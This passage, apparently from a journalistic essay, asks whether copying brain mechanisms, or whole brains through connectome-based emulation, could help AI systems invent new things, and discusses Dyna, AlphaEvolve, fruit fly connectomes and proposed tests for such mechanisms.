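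Games provide some clear comparisons of this kind. When DeepMind's researchers removed experience replay from their Atari program, its score on *Breakout* fell from about 317 to about 10. Hassabis and colleagues describe another system that stored particular experiences and chose actions that had worked in similar situations. The hippocampus may help people do something similar. The system learned much faster than ordinary programs, especially early on.

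These are large gains, but in learning rather than invention. The Atari program replays what happened, whereas the brain also seems to put known elements together in new orders. Dyna, a 1991 method inspired by theories of human mental models, comes closer to that. A program using Dyna learns how its actions change the world, simulates further steps, and learns from these as if they had happened. It can discover a new route through a maze, but it cannot simulate a kind of object that its model doesn't contain.

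Many AI systems already separate generating ideas from judging them, as the brain's default mode and executive control networks may do. AlphaEvolve is the most successful example discussed so far, but its design came from evolutionary search, not brain scans. The agent in Si and colleagues' study also scored its own ideas, but by how good they sounded, whereas AlphaEvolve's scorer measured the real goal. Copying the brain's division of labour won't help much unless builders can also copy how it judges ideas, which neuroscientists can't yet explain.

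Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, has tried adding a different mechanism. He thinks that people keep revising a network of concepts, and that a language model can't have truly new ideas because its connections are fixed after training. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines a language model with explicit concepts that the system can rearrange. The company says that when an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, the system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing, and the design worked.

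The Transformer journalist and her editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8 without the extra mechanism. Claude produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, and both systems may have drawn on that work. One informal trial can't show that the mechanism is useless, but the butterfly wing example is not evidence that it helps.

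A better test of a mechanism taken from the brain would use problems that a program or a laboratory can score and whose answers are not in the training data. The mechanism should also improve results more than using the same computation for extra attempts would. If several such mechanisms passed, builders would have a much stronger reason to look to the brain for the next one.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

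Engineers could try to avoid the question of which brain mechanisms matter by copying all of them. *Can we accurately bridge neurobiology to brain-inspired AGI* (Deca, Barry and Chakrabarty, 2024) describes one approach to AGI, whole brain emulation, in which engineers fully replicate the brain's physical structure. In principle, a good enough copy of an inventor's brain should be able to invent, even if nobody understood how it did so.

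The first step is a *connectome*, a map of every neuron and the connections between them. In 2024 researchers published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The following year another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with recordings of activity from many of the same cells. Both maps are a big advance on that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but a human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

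Size is only part of the problem. A map may show that one neuron connects to another without showing how strong the connection is or how it changes with experience. If a circuit has ten connections and each could be weak, medium or strong, the same wiring allows 3^10, or 59,049, possible circuits, which could behave very differently. Chemicals that spread through the brain can also change how a whole circuit responds, but most maps come from dead tissue, where those responses can't be observed.

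A map of the brain's connections can still be useful. Researchers have used the fly's connectome to build a simplified simulation of its whole brain, and it correctly predicted some of the neurons that make a fly start to feed. So a simulation can get some behaviour right without including every detail. But feeding is a largely innate response, and a simulation with fixed connections can't show how a fly learns.

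The essay in The Transmitter argues that complete maps have limited value for understanding, since ChatGPT's developers know all its connections and still can't fully explain how it works. This is a good warning to neuroscientists, but it is less of a problem for emulation, because a system like ChatGPT can run without being explained. However, ChatGPT's developers have everything required to run it, including the exact strength of each connection and the rules for combining them, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain.

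Deca and colleagues note that there is still no comprehensive framework for checking findings across neurobiology, computer models of the brain, brain-like chips and machine learning. Without one, it is hard to decide which details an emulation can leave out, so even copying a brain requires some understanding of it.

Kirkpatrick (2025) argues in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* that ordinary computers may be the wrong kind of machine for general AI. One of her reasons is that neurons are more complicated than transistors. But a computer can use many transistors to imitate one neuron. Another reason is that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers. Any one consistent set of axioms for arithmetic does leave some statements unproved, but a mathematician gets past that limit by adopting stronger axioms, and a computer can work with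 those too.

Emulation is therefore a possible route to AGI, but a poor basis for near-term forecasts. A useful early milestone would be a simulated fly that learns to avoid a new smell as a real fly does, because an emulation that can't learn is unlikely to invent anything.
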